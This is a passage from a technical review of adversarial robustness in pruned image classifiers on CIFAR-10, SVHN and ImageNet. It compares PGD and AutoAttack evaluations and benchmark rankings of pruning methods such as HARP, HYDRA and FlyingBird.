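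Running the original PGD attack on the same 1,000 images would have measured the drop much more precisely. AutoAttack succeeds on nearly every image where PGD does, so the drop would be roughly the share of images where only AutoAttack succeeds. If that share is 4%, its standard error is $\sqrt{0.04 \times 0.96/1000}$, or about 0.6 points.

Researchers still test on small samples. *Reducing information dependency does not cause training data privacy* (2026) runs AutoAttack on 1,024 images. To save computing power, *Sensitivity as a Double-Edged Sword* (2026) uses a fixed quarter of the CIFAR-10 test set, leaves out FAB and cuts the attacks from 100 steps to 40. It tests all its networks the same way, so comparisons between them should be more reliable than the accuracies themselves.

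### What the reported figures measured

**HYDRA.** The HYDRA results are the most reliable of the three. Sehwag and colleagues measured robustness using PGD with 50 steps and 10 restarts. On the full test set, the clean accuracy of all four networks is within 0.05 points of the figures in their paper, so the re-test almost certainly used their released networks. Apart from sampling error, the drops of 2.4 to 3.6 points are therefore due to the attack alone. An appendix to the HYDRA paper supports this, with an AutoAttack result of 44.8% for VGG16 at 95% sparsity, close to the 45.1% in the re-test.

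Sehwag and colleagues also submitted a HYDRA network to RobustBench, probably the one for which Liu and colleagues found 57.14% robust accuracy under AutoAttack. It is a WRN-28-10, which is much wider than the WRN-28-4 in the table. Its result is a poor guide to the smaller networks because wide networks lose less when pruned. At 90% sparsity, the WRN-28-10 lost only 0.3 points of robust accuracy under PGD. The WRN-28-4 lost 2.0 points according to the HYDRA paper's own table, where it fell from 57.2% to 55.2%, although the paper's text gives the loss as 1.4 points.

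**ATMC** has the largest drops, but they probably aren't drops from any figures that Gui and colleagues claimed. Gui and colleagues used PGD with seven steps, mostly at a budget of 4/255, and their CIFAR-10 network was a ResNet34. Their only table of results at 8/255 covers networks that keep at most 0.5% of their weights. The "reported" figures in the re-test therefore almost certainly come from networks that Piras and colleagues trained with the ATMC code.

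Those networks look different from the ones in the original paper. Gui and colleagues' ResNet34 kept 0.5% of its weights and had 75.69% clean accuracy and 48.75% robust accuracy at 8/255. The re-tested networks kept ten or twenty times as many weights and had higher clean accuracy, about 85%, but their reported robust accuracy was only 42% to 44%. They may have been trained at the original paper's default budget of 4/255 and tested at 8/255, since training against weaker attacks usually gives higher clean accuracy and less robustness. This is a guess, because the 2023 study doesn't state its budgets.

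RADMM's robustness on ResNet18 appears to rise by 0.70 points under the stronger attack. A stronger attack can't make a network more robust, so the gain must have another cause. It could be chance, as it is only about half a standard error. But 44.07% can't be a result on 1,000 images, because every such result is a multiple of 0.1%. It is either a misprint or a result on a different number of images.

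The reported figure of 43.37% is also doubtful. It is lower than the 44.17% reported for the sparser version of the same network, although removing more weights normally reduces robustness. It is also well below the 47.00% that the 2024 survey by Piras and colleagues lists as Ye and colleagues' published result for ResNet18 at a higher sparsity, 93.75%. Compared with 47.00%, the re-tested network's robustness would be about 3 points lower, a drop similar to HYDRA's.

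The AutoAttack results for RADMM look more dependable. The 2024 survey tested RADMM at the same two sparsities on the full test set and got robust accuracies of 43.68% and 42.56% for ResNet18, and 39.92% and 38.44% for VGG16. All four are within 0.6 points of the 2023 results. The clean accuracies agree to within 0.25 points, so the two studies may have tested the same networks.

### The 2024 comparison

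For the survey, Piras and colleagues also found 17 published CIFAR-10 results, from four methods, that relied on PGD alone, and compared them with their own AutoAttack results at 8/255. The AutoAttack figure was lower every time, by 3.9 points on average.

| Method | Network | What it removes | Sparsity, published / re-test | Published, PGD | Re-test, AutoAttack | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
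| RADMM | ResNet18 | weights | 93.75% / 90% | 47.00 | 43.68 | 3.32 |
| RobustBird | ResNet18 | weights | 90% / 90% | 49.09 | 43.35 | 5.74 |
| RobustBird | ResNet18 | weights | 95% / 95% | 47.53 | 44.60 | 2.93 |
| TwinRep | ResNet18 | weights | 90% / 90% | 49.30 | 42.93 | 6.37 |
| TwinRep | ResNet18 | weights | 95% / 95% | 47.10 | 41.47 | 5.63 |
| FlyingBird | ResNet18 | weights | 90% / 90% | 50.97 | 46.49 | 4.48 |
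| FlyingBird | ResNet18 | weights | 95% / 95% | 49.62 | 46.10 | 3.52 |
| RADMM | VGG16 | weights | 93.75% / 90% | 45.00 | 39.92 | 5.08 |
| RobustBird | VGG16 | weights | 90% / 90% | 47.09 | 41.62 | 5.47 |
| FlyingBird | VGG16 | weights | 90% / 90% | 48.45 | 43.95 | 4.50 |
| RADMM | ResNet18 | filters | 50% / 50% | 45.00 | 42.68 | 2.32 |
| RADMM | ResNet18 | filters | 75% / 75% | 44.00 | 40.79 | 3.21 |
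| RADMM | ResNet18 | filters | 93.75% / 90% | 39.00 | 37.30 | 1.70 |
| TwinRep | ResNet18 | filters | 50% / 50% | 48.60 | 45.58 | 3.02 |
| RADMM | VGG16 | filters | 50% / 50% | 42.00 | 39.67 | 2.33 |
| RADMM | VGG16 | filters | 75% / 75% | 41.00 | 37.74 | 3.26 |
| RADMM | VGG16 | filters | 93.75% / 90% | 35.00 | 31.79 | 3.21 |

Three of the printed differences don't match the accuracies beside them. The survey lists 3.32 instead of 3.52 for FlyingBird on ResNet18 at 95% sparsity, 5.74 instead of 5.47 for RobustBird on VGG16, and 2.32 instead of 2.33 for RADMM on VGG16 with half its filters removed. Correcting them doesn't change the range of the differences, which is 1.70 to 6.37 points.

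This comparison covers more methods than the 2023 study and avoids its sampling error, but it has a serious weakness. Piras and colleagues pruned and trained the networks again from the published code, so the two figures in each row generally belong to different networks. If $A$ is the original network and $B$ the new one, the difference splits into two parts:

$$R_{\mathrm{PGD}}(A) - R_{\mathrm{AA}}(B) = \big[R_{\mathrm{PGD}}(A) - R_{\mathrm{AA}}(A)\big] + \big[R_{\mathrm{AA}}(A) - R_{\mathrm{AA}}(B)\big]$$

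where $R_{\mathrm{PGD}}$ and $R_{\mathrm{AA}}$ are the robust accuracies under PGD and AutoAttack. Only the first bracket is overestimation. The second is the difference between the two networks, and nobody can calculate it without attacking the original.

HYDRA is not in this table, but it shows how large the second bracket can be. Sehwag and colleagues trained their released VGG16 networks with 500,000 additional images, which the 2024 survey left out to make the comparison with other methods fair. At 90% sparsity, the released network scored 46.70% under AutoAttack in 2023, and the survey's new network scored 43.81% in 2024. Comparing the published PGD figure of 49.5% with the new network's score would give a difference of 5.7 points, but about half of that would be due to the change in training.

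Failed reproductions can cause even larger errors. Piras and colleagues report that their CIFAR-10 results differed from the published ones by about 5 points for MAD and about 15 for RST. The second bracket can be negative if the new network is more robust than the original. For example, the dense ResNet18 in the HARP paper had 45.30% robust accuracy under AutoAttack, while the one Piras and colleagues trained for HARP had 49.48%.

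Random variation between training runs is probably a much smaller problem. *Time-Efficient Evaluation and Enhancement of Adversarial Robustness in Deep Neural Networks* (2025) repeated several kinds of adversarial training on a dense network, using three random seeds for each. The standard deviations under AutoAttack at 8/255 ranged from 0.09 to 0.34 points. Sparse networks may vary more, but a discrepancy of several points more likely comes from a different recipe or a bug.

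Some of the largest differences in the table may be partly due to poor reproduction. The new RobustBird ResNet18 was more robust at 95% sparsity than at 90%, the reverse of the published results, so the network at 90% may have turned out badly. TwinRep has the largest difference, 6.37 points, for a ResNet18 with 90% of its individual weights removed. At the same sparsity, the version with whole filters removed scored higher, at 44.30% against 42.93%. Removing filters normally does more harm, so the new network with individual weights removed may be less robust than the method can achieve.

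The mismatch in sparsity has the opposite effect for RADMM. Its published figures are for networks with 93.75% of their weights removed, while the new networks had only 90% removed and should therefore have been more robust. Interpolating between the survey's results at 90% and 95% gives robustness of about 42.8% for ResNet18 and 38.8% for VGG16 at 93.75%. This would increase the differences for pruning individual weights from 3.32 to about 4.2 points for ResNet18 and from 5.08 to about 6.2 points for VGG16.

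The two studies also differ on the effect of sparsity. In the 2023 study, the sparser network had the larger drop in all six pairs, as Piras and colleagues noted. In the 2024 study, the three methods with results for pruning individual weights at both 90% and 95% sparsity had smaller differences at 95%. So it is unclear whether PGD overestimates robustness more in sparser networks.

### Do dense networks have the same gap?

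PGD also overestimates the robustness of dense networks. Sehwag and colleagues made the most direct comparison by running both attacks on a dense VGG16 and on the version they had pruned to 95% sparsity.

| VGG16 on CIFAR-10 | PGD, 50 steps | AutoAttack | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dense | 51.9 | 48.3 | 3.6 |
| 95% sparsity | 48.7 | 44.8 | 3.9 |
| Loss from pruning | 3.2 | 3.5 | |

The HYDRA paper reports the gap for the pruned network as 3.7, but its own figures give 3.9. Either value is close to the gap for the dense network. Running PGD with 100 restarts also affected both networks similarly, lowering robust accuracy by a further 0.7 points for the dense network and 0.6 for the pruned one.

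Croce and Hein also found gaps of 0.7 to 3.6 points for three other dense, adversarially trained networks, using APGD with cross-entropy loss. The pruning papers used plain PGD. Chen and colleagues, for instance, tested RobustBird and FlyingBird mainly with 20-step PGD. Plain PGD is usually weaker than APGD, so the gaps in those papers should be somewhat larger. A gap of 3 or 4 points is thus about normal for an adversarially trained network, pruned or not. Gaps of 5 points or more are harder to explain this way, but they come from ATMC, whose reported figures are uncertain, from new networks in the 2024 comparison, and in one case from RADMM's VGG16.

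If PGD overstates the robustness of the dense and pruned networks equally, the difference between them is still accurate. Pruning lowered the robust accuracy of HYDRA's VGG16 by 3.2 points under PGD and 3.5 under AutoAttack, so the claim that pruning reduces robustness only slightly holds almost unchanged under the stronger attack, though this is only one network. The dense and pruned accuracies must also come from the same attack. Comparing the pruned network's 48.7% under PGD with the dense network's 48.3% under AutoAttack would make it seem that removing 95% of the weights had improved robustness.

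Some researchers still rely on weaker attacks. *Understanding Fault Tolerance of Adversarially Robust Pruned Models* (2026) removes up to 80% of the weights by magnitude pruning and measures robustness with FGSM and PGD. The robust accuracies it reports are probably a few points too high, but its comparisons between pruned and unpruned networks should be less affected.

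## How do the methods rank at equal sparsity under the same attack?

Piras and colleagues' benchmark uses two networks, ResNet18 and VGG16, and two image datasets, CIFAR-10 and SVHN (small colour photographs of house numbers). They pruned every network to fixed sparsities of 90%, 95% and 99% when removing individual weights, and 50%, 75% and 90% when removing whole filters, which does more harm. They then ran AutoAttack at 8/255 on the whole test set.

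The comparison includes only methods with working public code. The survey's text gives the number of available implementations as 11, but only ten methods appear in its tables. All ten have a version that deletes individual weights. RADMM, HARP, PwoA and TwinRep also have one that deletes filters, although the survey's taxonomy lists PwoA as deleting individual weights only. Code also existed for SR-GKP and BCS-P, but Piras and colleagues could not fix its bugs or adapt it to their networks.

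Fourteen versions of the pruning methods, each at three sparsities on two networks and two datasets, make 168 pruned networks. The tables have results for 154 of them, and the 14 missing results are all on SVHN. Each method in the benchmark keeps its own training recipe, and the methods that prune after training start from dense models that differ in robustness.

### Deleting individual weights on CIFAR-10

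Each cell in the table gives robust accuracy under AutoAttack, then clean accuracy. The rows are ordered by the last column, which is the unweighted average of each method's six robust accuracies.

| Method | ResNet18, 90% | ResNet18, 95% | ResNet18, 99% | VGG16, 90% | VGG16, 95% | VGG16, 99% | Average robust |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| FlyingBird | 46.49 / 80.69 | 46.10 / 77.42 | 42.02 / 75.40 | 43.95 / 76.72 | 44.47 / 75.22 | 40.49 / 72.49 | 43.9 |
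| HARP | 45.40 / 83.38 | 45.69 / 83.38 | 45.50 / 83.11 | 42.83 / 80.70 | 41.21 / 80.26 | 42.02 / 79.42 | 43.8 |
| HYDRA | 43.34 / 76.74 | 42.45 / 76.16 | 38.80 / 72.21 | 43.81 / 78.31 | 42.61 / 76.58 | 35.56 / 70.59 | 41.1 |
| RobustBird | 43.35 / 78.16 | 44.60 / 79.27 | 37.08 / 69.36 | 41.62 / 73.95 | 41.80 / 76.16 | 37.46 / 67.94 | 41.0 |
| TwinRep | 42.93 / 76.37 | 41.47 / 73.19 | 36.10 / 64.97 | 41.84 / 75.36 | 40.81 / 74.16 | 38.49 / 69.95 | 40.3 |
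| RADMM | 43.68 / 80.54 | 42.56 / 79.33 | 37.21 / 71.17 | 39.92 / 74.76 | 38.44 / 72.67 | 31.30 / 57.69 | 38.9 |
| Li20 | 41.31 / 77.39 | 39.29 / 73.54 | 31.37 / 59.42 | 39.26 / 75.66 | 38.27 / 69.27 | 31.24 / 58.49 | 36.8 |
| MAD | 41.10 / 73.67 | 38.96 / 70.70 | 29.26 / 58.90 | 39.80 / 72.09 | 38.10 / 70.45 | 25.90 / 43.35 | 35.5 |
| PwoA | 45.35 / 83.29 | 41.25 / 82.58 | 28.95 / 76.33 | 30.49 / 67.50 | 26.39 / 65.85 | 15.43 / 58.36 | 31.3 |
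| RST | 14.31 / 60.92 | 16.76 / 56.93 | 15.16 / 48.90 | 26.99 / 75.81 | 23.94 / 71.45 | 14.80 / 64.16 | 18.7 |

FlyingBird and HARP rank highest, and their averages are almost equal. Only these two exceed 40% robust accuracy at 99% sparsity, and both do so on both networks. FlyingBird leads at 90% and 95%, and HARP leads at 99%. HARP also has the highest clean accuracy in all six columns, by almost seven points at 99% on each network. These ranks apply only to a perturbation budget of 8/255, and the order changes at other budgets.

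Piras and colleagues overstate slightly when they write that the two methods consistently outperform the rest. On VGG16, HYDRA beats HARP at 90% and 95% sparsity. At 95%, RobustBird also beats HARP, which comes fourth.

HARP's most striking claim held up in the re-test. Its ResNet18 has about the same robust accuracy at all three sparsities, and its 45.50% at 99% is close to the 45.58% that Zhao and Wressnegger published. PwoA's rank depends on the sparsity. On ResNet18 at 90%, it is level with HARP and among the best methods, but its accuracy is more than 16 points lower at 99%, where it beats only RST.

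Many of the smaller gaps don't settle which method ranks higher. On 10,000 images, the standard error of a robust accuracy near 45% is about half a point. FlyingBird's lead over HYDRA on VGG16 at 90% sparsity is 0.14 points, or 14 images. Each result also comes from a single trained network, so the benchmark doesn't show how much results vary between training runs.

### Deleting whole filters

TwinRep is well ahead here. The table shows robust accuracy on CIFAR-10.

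| Method | ResNet18, 50% | ResNet18, 75% | ResNet18, 90% | VGG16, 50% | VGG16, 75% | VGG16, 90% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| TwinRep | 45.58 | 45.21 | 44.30 | 43.13 | 42.77 | 42.14 |
| HARP | 42.73 | 42.09 | 41.59 | 40.01 | 39.14 | 35.62 |
| RADMM | 42.68 | 40.79 | 37.30 | 39.67 | 37.74 | 31.79 |
| PwoA | 44.79 | 37.85 | 28.56 | 30.15 | 24.91 | 18.39 |

TwinRep's robust accuracy falls by about one point between 50% and 90% sparsity. At 90%, the only sparsity tested with both weight and filter pruning, HARP, RADMM and PwoA are more robust after weight pruning than after filter pruning. TwinRep is the exception on both networks, so its weight-pruning runs probably went badly, and it may deserve a higher rank in the first table.

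### SVHN and ImageNet

The SVHN results are much more erratic. The next table gives robust accuracy after pruning individual weights. A dash means the survey has no result for that network.

| Method | ResNet18, 90% | ResNet18, 95% | ResNet18, 99% | VGG16, 90% | VGG16, 95% | VGG16, 99% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| FlyingBird | 39.81 | 47.43 | 41.80 | 49.04 | 49.94 | 48.80 |
| TwinRep | 46.72 | 47.16 | 43.44 | 45.54 | 44.33 | 43.55 |
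| HARP | 45.39 | 45.95 | 34.42 | 44.00 | 44.17 | 44.36 |
| HYDRA | 44.12 | 45.29 | 34.20 | 45.85 | 44.57 | 40.30 |
| RobustBird | 46.23 | 47.26 | 42.62 | 42.81 | 41.64 | – |
| RST | 34.15 | 31.94 | 25.35 | 43.99 | 41.91 | 41.25 |
| RADMM | – | – | – | 44.40 | 42.99 | 37.91 |
| PwoA | 42.66 | 39.50 | 29.58 | 38.95 | 35.20 | 21.46 |
| Li20 | 43.62 | 19.98 | 13.09 | 26.31 | 20.39 | 14.56 |
| MAD | – | – | – | 37.46 | 24.90 | – |

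On VGG16, FlyingBird leads by three to five points. On ResNet18, it ranks seventh of the eight methods with a result at 90% sparsity but first at 95%, where it is 7.6 points more robust. Removing more weights should not improve robustness that much, so the network at 90% probably trained badly. HARP keeps its robustness on VGG16 but loses more than 11 points between 95% and 99% sparsity on ResNet18, where it ends level with HYDRA. TwinRep ranks in the middle on CIFAR-10 but is first or close to first on ResNet18 at every sparsity.

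When whole filters are removed, HARP ranks first on ResNet18 and TwinRep ranks first on VGG16 at all three sparsities, so TwinRep's first place in every filter-pruning comparison on CIFAR-10 does not carry over either. Only PwoA behaves consistently, losing robustness quickly as sparsity rises on both datasets, whether it removes weights or filters.

Piras and colleagues also compared HARP and HYDRA on ImageNet, pruning individual weights from a larger network, ResNet50. HARP's robust accuracy was 23.35% at 90% sparsity, 22.88% at 95% and 12.56% at 99%. HYDRA's was 21.36%, 19.71% and 10.37%. HARP led by two or three points at each sparsity, but it lost almost half of its robust accuracy between 95% and 99%, so its flat results on CIFAR-10 evidently don't hold in general.

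### Failed reproductions and new submissions

A method can rank low because it is poor or because others could not reproduce its reported results. On CIFAR-10, MAD scored about 5 points below the results in its paper. Adding those points at 90% sparsity would move it from ninth place to second on ResNet18 and from seventh to first on VGG16. At 99% sparsity, it would still be well behind HARP and FlyingBird. Zhao and Wressnegger also had trouble reproducing MAD, so the cause may be the public code or a missing detail in the recipe.

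RST, which fell about 15 points short, is harder to judge. It never trains its weights, so a low score is expected, and adding those points would still leave it last on ResNet18 at 90% sparsity. But with VGG16 at 99% sparsity, it reached 41.25% on SVHN, slightly more than HYDRA, so its 14.80% on CIFAR-10 with the same network and sparsity probably understates its robustness.

SVHN caused the most failures. Several methods had no code for it, so Piras and colleagues had to extend RADMM, PwoA, RobustBird, FlyingBird and Li20. RADMM accounts for nine of the 14 missing results, MAD for four and RobustBird for one. Some completed runs also look like failures. Li20's ResNet18 at 99% sparsity classified only 36.71% of unmodified images correctly, and RADMM's VGG16 had lower clean accuracy at 95% sparsity (52.24%) than at 99% (64.91%). Piras and colleagues therefore draw their conclusions mainly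 from CIFAR-10 and use SVHN only as a check.

The benchmark also has a public leaderboard, so that better networks can replace the ones that failed. To submit a method, researchers fill in a description of when and how it prunes, which produces a JSON file, run the benchmark's code on their saved networks, and post both sets of output as an issue in the project's GitHub repository. The maintainers evaluate the submission themselves before they update the leaderboard. They also welcome networks from the original researchers where the benchmark's own attempt fell short. None of these steps standardises the training recipe, so an entry could rank higher because of better training rather than better pruning.

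### Does layer-wise sparsity explain the lead?

Piras and colleagues suppose that FlyingBird and HARP do well because they optimise the sparsity of each layer as they go. Most of the other methods either prune every layer by the same proportion or apply one threshold to the whole network. Zhao and Wressnegger also say that compressing layers unequally is crucial to HARP's results.

The idea is plausible because pruning every layer by the same percentage leaves small layers with very few weights. At 99% sparsity, the first layer of VGG16 keeps 17 weights, so at least 47 of its 64 filters are empty. The last layers have over two million weights each and still keep more than 20,000 each.

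FlyingBird's high rank is weak evidence for the hypothesis because FlyingBird differs from most of the other methods in several ways. The most similar method is RobustBird, which also lets sparsity vary between layers but trains with a fixed mask. FlyingBird beats RobustBird in all six CIFAR-10 columns, by 1.5 to 4.9 points. This could be because FlyingBird distributes sparsity across the layers better, or equally because it can restore weights that were wrongly pruned.

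HARP and HYDRA are a better comparison because they differ mainly in that HARP also learns what share of its weights each layer keeps. On ResNet18, HARP leads by 2.1 points at 90% sparsity, 3.2 at 95% and 6.7 at 99%. On VGG16, it trails by 1.0 point at 90% and 1.4 at 95%, but leads by 6.5 at 99%. HARP's dense models were already more robust than HYDRA's, by 2.6 points on ResNet18 and 2.3 on VGG16, so only its leads at 99% are clearly too large for that head start to explain. This fits the hypothesis, since small layers run out of weights only at high sparsity.

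Comparing each method's robust accuracy at 90% and 99% sparsity removes some of the differences in training between methods. On VGG16, the three methods that prune an equal share of each layer and train their weights (HYDRA, RADMM and PwoA) lost between 8 and 15 points. Of the six that prune unequal shares, four lost less than 4.2 points, while Li20 lost 8.0 and MAD 13.9. This pattern mostly disappears on ResNet18, where HYDRA lost 4.5 points, about as much as FlyingBird and less than RobustBird, TwinRep, Li20 or MAD. Being able to prune layers by different amounts is therefore not enough to make a method robust at 99% sparsity.

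Piras and colleagues cite two further pieces of evidence that optimising the distribution of sparsity across layers is what matters. The first is that Heracles, the method on which HARP builds, improved on RADMM and HYDRA by optimising each layer's sparsity, but Heracles is not in the benchmark and its own paper did not use AutoAttack. The second is TwinRep's success in deleting filters. TwinRep lets sparsity differ between layers but does not optimise the differences. HARP does optimise them, yet it scores about 3 points lower than TwinRep on ResNet18 and up to 6.5 lower on VGG16, which, if anything, counts against the claim.

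Two experiments change little besides how sparsity is distributed across layers. In the HARP paper's ablation on ResNet18 at 99% sparsity, learning this distribution as well as the pruning scores raised accuracy under ten-step PGD by almost seven points, a gain too large to attribute to the attack. Piras and colleagues used an existing formula to distribute sparsity unequally in plain magnitude pruning, which raised accuracy under AutoAttack by 2.4 to 6.9 points.

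Unequal layer-wise sparsity very probably helps, most of all when few weights remain. It is much less certain that a method needs to optimise the distribution, because the formula gave large gains without any optimisation. Settling this would require running HARP with the formula's shares instead of its learned ones, starting from the same dense model and using the same fine-tuning.

### Equal sparsity is not equal cost

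Sparsity counts every weight once, but some weights cost far more to use than others. An image network slides each filter across the image and reuses its weights at every position, so the number of multiplications per image is

$$M = \sum_{l} n_l\, a_l$$

where $n_l$ is the number of weights left in layer $l$ and $a_l$ the number of positions at which the layer applies them. In the usual VGG16 for CIFAR-10, the first two layers apply each weight at 1,024 positions. The image shrinks on its way through the network, and the last three filter layers apply each weight at only four. Deleting a weight near the input therefore saves 256 times as many multiplications as deleting one near the output.

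The 13 filter layers of this network have about 14.7 million weights and need about 313 million multiplications. Deleting 90% of the weights in every layer leaves 31 million multiplications. A method could also reach 90% sparsity by keeping the first six layers whole and deleting 97.6% of the weights in the other seven, but the network would then need 157 million multiplications, five times as many.

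The example is extreme, but methods that can prune the early layers less, as HARP and FlyingBird can, may gain robustness partly by using more computation. The benchmark's tables list only accuracy, so they don't show whether these two leaders need more computation than HYDRA or RADMM at the same sparsity.

Storage also does not shrink exactly in line with sparsity, because when individual weights are deleted, the file must record where the remaining ones belong. With 32 bits for each remaining weight and one bit per original position to mark whether its weight remains, a network takes up 13% of its original size at 90% sparsity and 4% at 99%. Other encodings take less space at 99%, but all add some overhead. The speed-up on ordinary hardware is even smaller than the storage saving, because processors handle full blocks of numbers much more efficiently than scattered ones.

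Deleting filters avoids both problems, but it makes the percentages harder to compare. The survey's definition of sparsity counts whichever units a method removes, weights or filters. If a method deletes half the filters in two successive layers, the second layer keeps only a quarter of its weights, because each remaining filter also has half as many inputs. At 90%, it would keep about 1%. When sparsity is counted in filters, a network at 90% is therefore closer in size to one with 99% of its individual weights removed than to one with 90% removed, and some of the apparent harm from deleting filters comes from comparing a much smaller network with a larger one. Methods that count deleted weights instead would not have this problem.

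Of the two leading methods, FlyingBird should take less compute to train if both run for a similar number of epochs, because it does not need the dense model that HARP starts from.

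## How much of the ranking comes from unequal training?

One pruned network can be more robust than another because its method kept better weights, or simply because it had better training. To credit the pruning rule, a comparison must hold six other things equal:

- the training images
- the dense model that pruning starts from
- the adversarial loss (ordinary PGD training, TRADES or MART), both before pruning and in fine-tuning
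- the number of epochs before, during and after pruning
- the learning-rate schedule
- the rule for choosing which saved network to report, since picking the one that does best on the test images inflates its score

In the 2024 benchmark, Piras and colleagues equalised the training images by leaving out HYDRA's additional ones. They did not equalise the dense models, and they list those models' accuracies for the five methods that prune after training. The methods' own papers also use different losses, and PwoA fine-tunes by distillation. Piras and colleagues don't report the number of epochs, the learning rates or how they chose the final networks, so readers can't tell from their paper whether these were equal.

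### Unequal dense models

The table shows each dense model's robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 under AutoAttack, and how many points that accuracy fell when the pruning method deleted individual weights. Negative values mean that accuracy rose.

| Method | ResNet18, dense | Loss at 90% | Loss at 95% | Loss at 99% | VGG16, dense | Loss at 90% | Loss at 95% | Loss at 99% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
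| HARP | 49.48 | 4.08 | 3.79 | 3.98 | 45.09 | 2.26 | 3.88 | 3.07 |
| PwoA | 49.48 | 4.13 | 8.23 | 20.53 | 45.09 | 14.60 | 18.70 | 29.66 |
| HYDRA | 46.92 | 3.58 | 4.47 | 8.12 | 42.78 | −1.03 | 0.17 | 7.22 |
| RADMM | 44.42 | 0.74 | 1.86 | 7.21 | 41.59 | 1.67 | 3.15 | 10.29 |
| MAD | 43.50 | 2.40 | 4.54 | 14.24 | 40.30 | 0.50 | 2.20 | 14.40 |

On ResNet18 at 90% sparsity, HARP's pruned network is the most robust of the five, but it lost more robustness to pruning than HYDRA's and much more than RADMM's. Among these three methods, the more robust the dense model was, the more it lost. HARP led RADMM by 5.06 points before pruning and by only 1.72 after. At 99% sparsity, however, HARP lost the least on both networks, so it ranks high there whether methods are compared by final robustness or by loss from pruning.

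HARP and PwoA started from the same dense models, so PwoA's poor results at high sparsity must come from its pruning or its distillation. FlyingBird, RobustBird, TwinRep and Li20 are missing from the table because they don't prune a finished dense model, so this check can't show whether FlyingBird's first place comes from unequal training.

The loss from pruning is a flawed measure too, because fine-tuning gives the pruned model additional training. If the dense model stopped improving too early, fine-tuning may add robustness that hides the damage from pruning. HYDRA's VGG16 gained about a point of robustness after losing 90% of its weights. A fair comparison would train the dense model for the same number of extra epochs, but the benchmark doesn't include this.

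The loss also depends on how good the dense model was. HARP's dense models in the benchmark are almost certainly the ones Zhao and Wressnegger trained with TRADES, because their clean and robust accuracies match to the hundredth of a point on both networks and both datasets. The 4.18-point gap between the benchmark's dense ResNet18 and the one with 45.30% robust accuracy in the HARP paper therefore comes from the difference between TRADES and PGD training, not from a failure to reproduce the original.

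Zhao and Wressnegger took dense models, each trained with one of three kinds of adversarial training, and pruned them to 99% sparsity using HARP, HYDRA and RADMM. The results below are robust accuracies under AutoAttack on CIFAR-10.

| Network | Training loss | Dense | HARP | HYDRA | RADMM |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet18 | PGD | 45.30 | 45.58 | 40.89 | 37.64 |
| ResNet18 | TRADES | 49.48 | 45.53 | 41.99 | 36.69 |
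| ResNet18 | MART | 46.39 | 44.89 | 42.08 | 36.68 |
| VGG16 | PGD | 42.12 | 42.48 | 36.15 | 32.21 |
| VGG16 | TRADES | 45.09 | 42.65 | 35.67 | 30.99 |
| VGG16 | MART | 42.20 | 42.20 | 36.45 | 29.48 |

The ResNet18 trained with TRADES started 4.18 points ahead of the one trained with PGD, but was 0.05 points behind after HARP pruned both to 99% sparsity. HYDRA and RADMM also preserved little or none of the initial advantage. HARP's better dense models therefore probably explain little of its benchmark lead at 99% sparsity. They might explain more at 90%, where more of the original network remains.

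The table also shows an exception to HARP's best-known claim, that it can remove 99% of the weights without reducing robustness. The claim holds for the ResNet18 trained with PGD, but the one trained with TRADES lost 3.95 points. Someone choosing between a dense and a pruned network would compare the pruned one with the best dense model available, and by that standard HARP reduces robustness.

### Methods that start from the same dense model

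HARP ranks first, HYDRA second and RADMM third in all six rows of the HARP paper's comparison at 99% sparsity on CIFAR-10, so unequal dense models don't explain this order. HARP leads HYDRA by 2.8 to 4.7 points on ResNet18 and by 5.8 to 7.0 on VGG16. These results come from HARP's developers, who had more reason to tune HARP than its rivals.

Sehwag and colleagues also compared HYDRA with RADMM using the same dense VGG16 and adversarial training that Ye and colleagues had used for RADMM. Under PGD, HYDRA led by 0.7 points at 90% sparsity, 1.1 at 95% and 3.8 at 99%. In the benchmark, its lead on VGG16 was 3.9, 4.2 and 4.3 points under AutoAttack.

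The two comparisons agree at 99%, but at 90% HYDRA's lead shrinks to less than a fifth of its original size once both methods have the same starting point and training. The change of attack could account for some of the drop. The pruning stage was still unequal, as RADMM spent 100 epochs on it and HYDRA spent 20. Both methods also had 100 epochs of dense training and 100 of fine-tuning, so RADMM trained for 300 epochs in total and HYDRA for 220, which means HYDRA's lead did not come from a larger budget.

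MAD also looks better with matched training, at least at moderate sparsity. Zhao and Wressnegger applied HARP in the setting of MAD's own paper and compared it with MAD's published results. At 90% sparsity on CIFAR-10, under ten-step PGD, MAD had 52.98% robust accuracy on ResNet18 and HARP had 53.46%. On VGG16, MAD was ahead, with 51.75% against 50.94%. In the benchmark, HARP leads MAD at this sparsity by 4.3 points on ResNet18 and 3.0 on VGG16. Most of that gap probably comes from unequal training or a failed reproduction, though results from one weak attack aren't enough to prove it. At 99% sparsity, MAD is still worse than HARP. It was only about as robust as HARP was at 99.9%, even though it kept ten times as many weights.

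### HARP and HYDRA with one recipe

The nearest thing to a fully matched comparison is in the 2025 paper on S2AP, a technique that makes the search for a mask less sensitive to small changes in the scores. Piras and colleagues ran HARP and HYDRA from the same dense models and used TRADES throughout, with 100 epochs of training before pruning, 20 of pruning and 100 of fine-tuning. During training, PGD took ten steps of size 2/255 within a budget of 8/255.

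The table gives their robust accuracies on CIFAR-10 under AutoAttack. The number after ± is the standard deviation between runs.

| Network | Sparsity | HARP | HARP with S2AP | HYDRA | HYDRA with S2AP |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet18 | 80% | 48.86 ± 0.16 | 50.10 ± 0.21 | 47.55 ± 0.81 | 48.30 ± 0.91 |
| ResNet18 | 90% | 49.47 ± 0.24 | 50.34 ± 0.33 | 46.76 ± 1.34 | 47.27 ± 1.09 |
| ResNet18 | 95% | 48.29 ± 0.44 | 49.50 ± 0.46 | 42.95 ± 1.38 | 44.21 ± 0.92 |
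| ResNet18 | 99% | 42.24 ± 0.13 | 42.98 ± 0.39 | 36.10 ± 1.41 | 37.24 ± 1.20 |
| VGG16 | 80% | 45.20 ± 0.69 | 45.93 ± 0.34 | 44.63 ± 0.09 | 44.95 ± 0.12 |
| VGG16 | 90% | 45.53 ± 0.47 | 46.26 ± 0.41 | 43.07 ± 0.23 | 43.57 ± 0.06 |
| VGG16 | 95% | 44.74 ± 0.23 | 45.67 ± 0.11 | 40.75 ± 0.72 | 41.48 ± 0.83 |
| VGG16 | 99% | 41.38 ± 0.88 | 42.04 ± 0.36 | 33.24 ± 1.44 | 34.09 ± 1.04 |
| WRN-28-4 | 80% | 50.08 ± 0.67 | 51.28 ± 0.74 | 50.17 ± 0.68 | 50.79 ± 0.47 |
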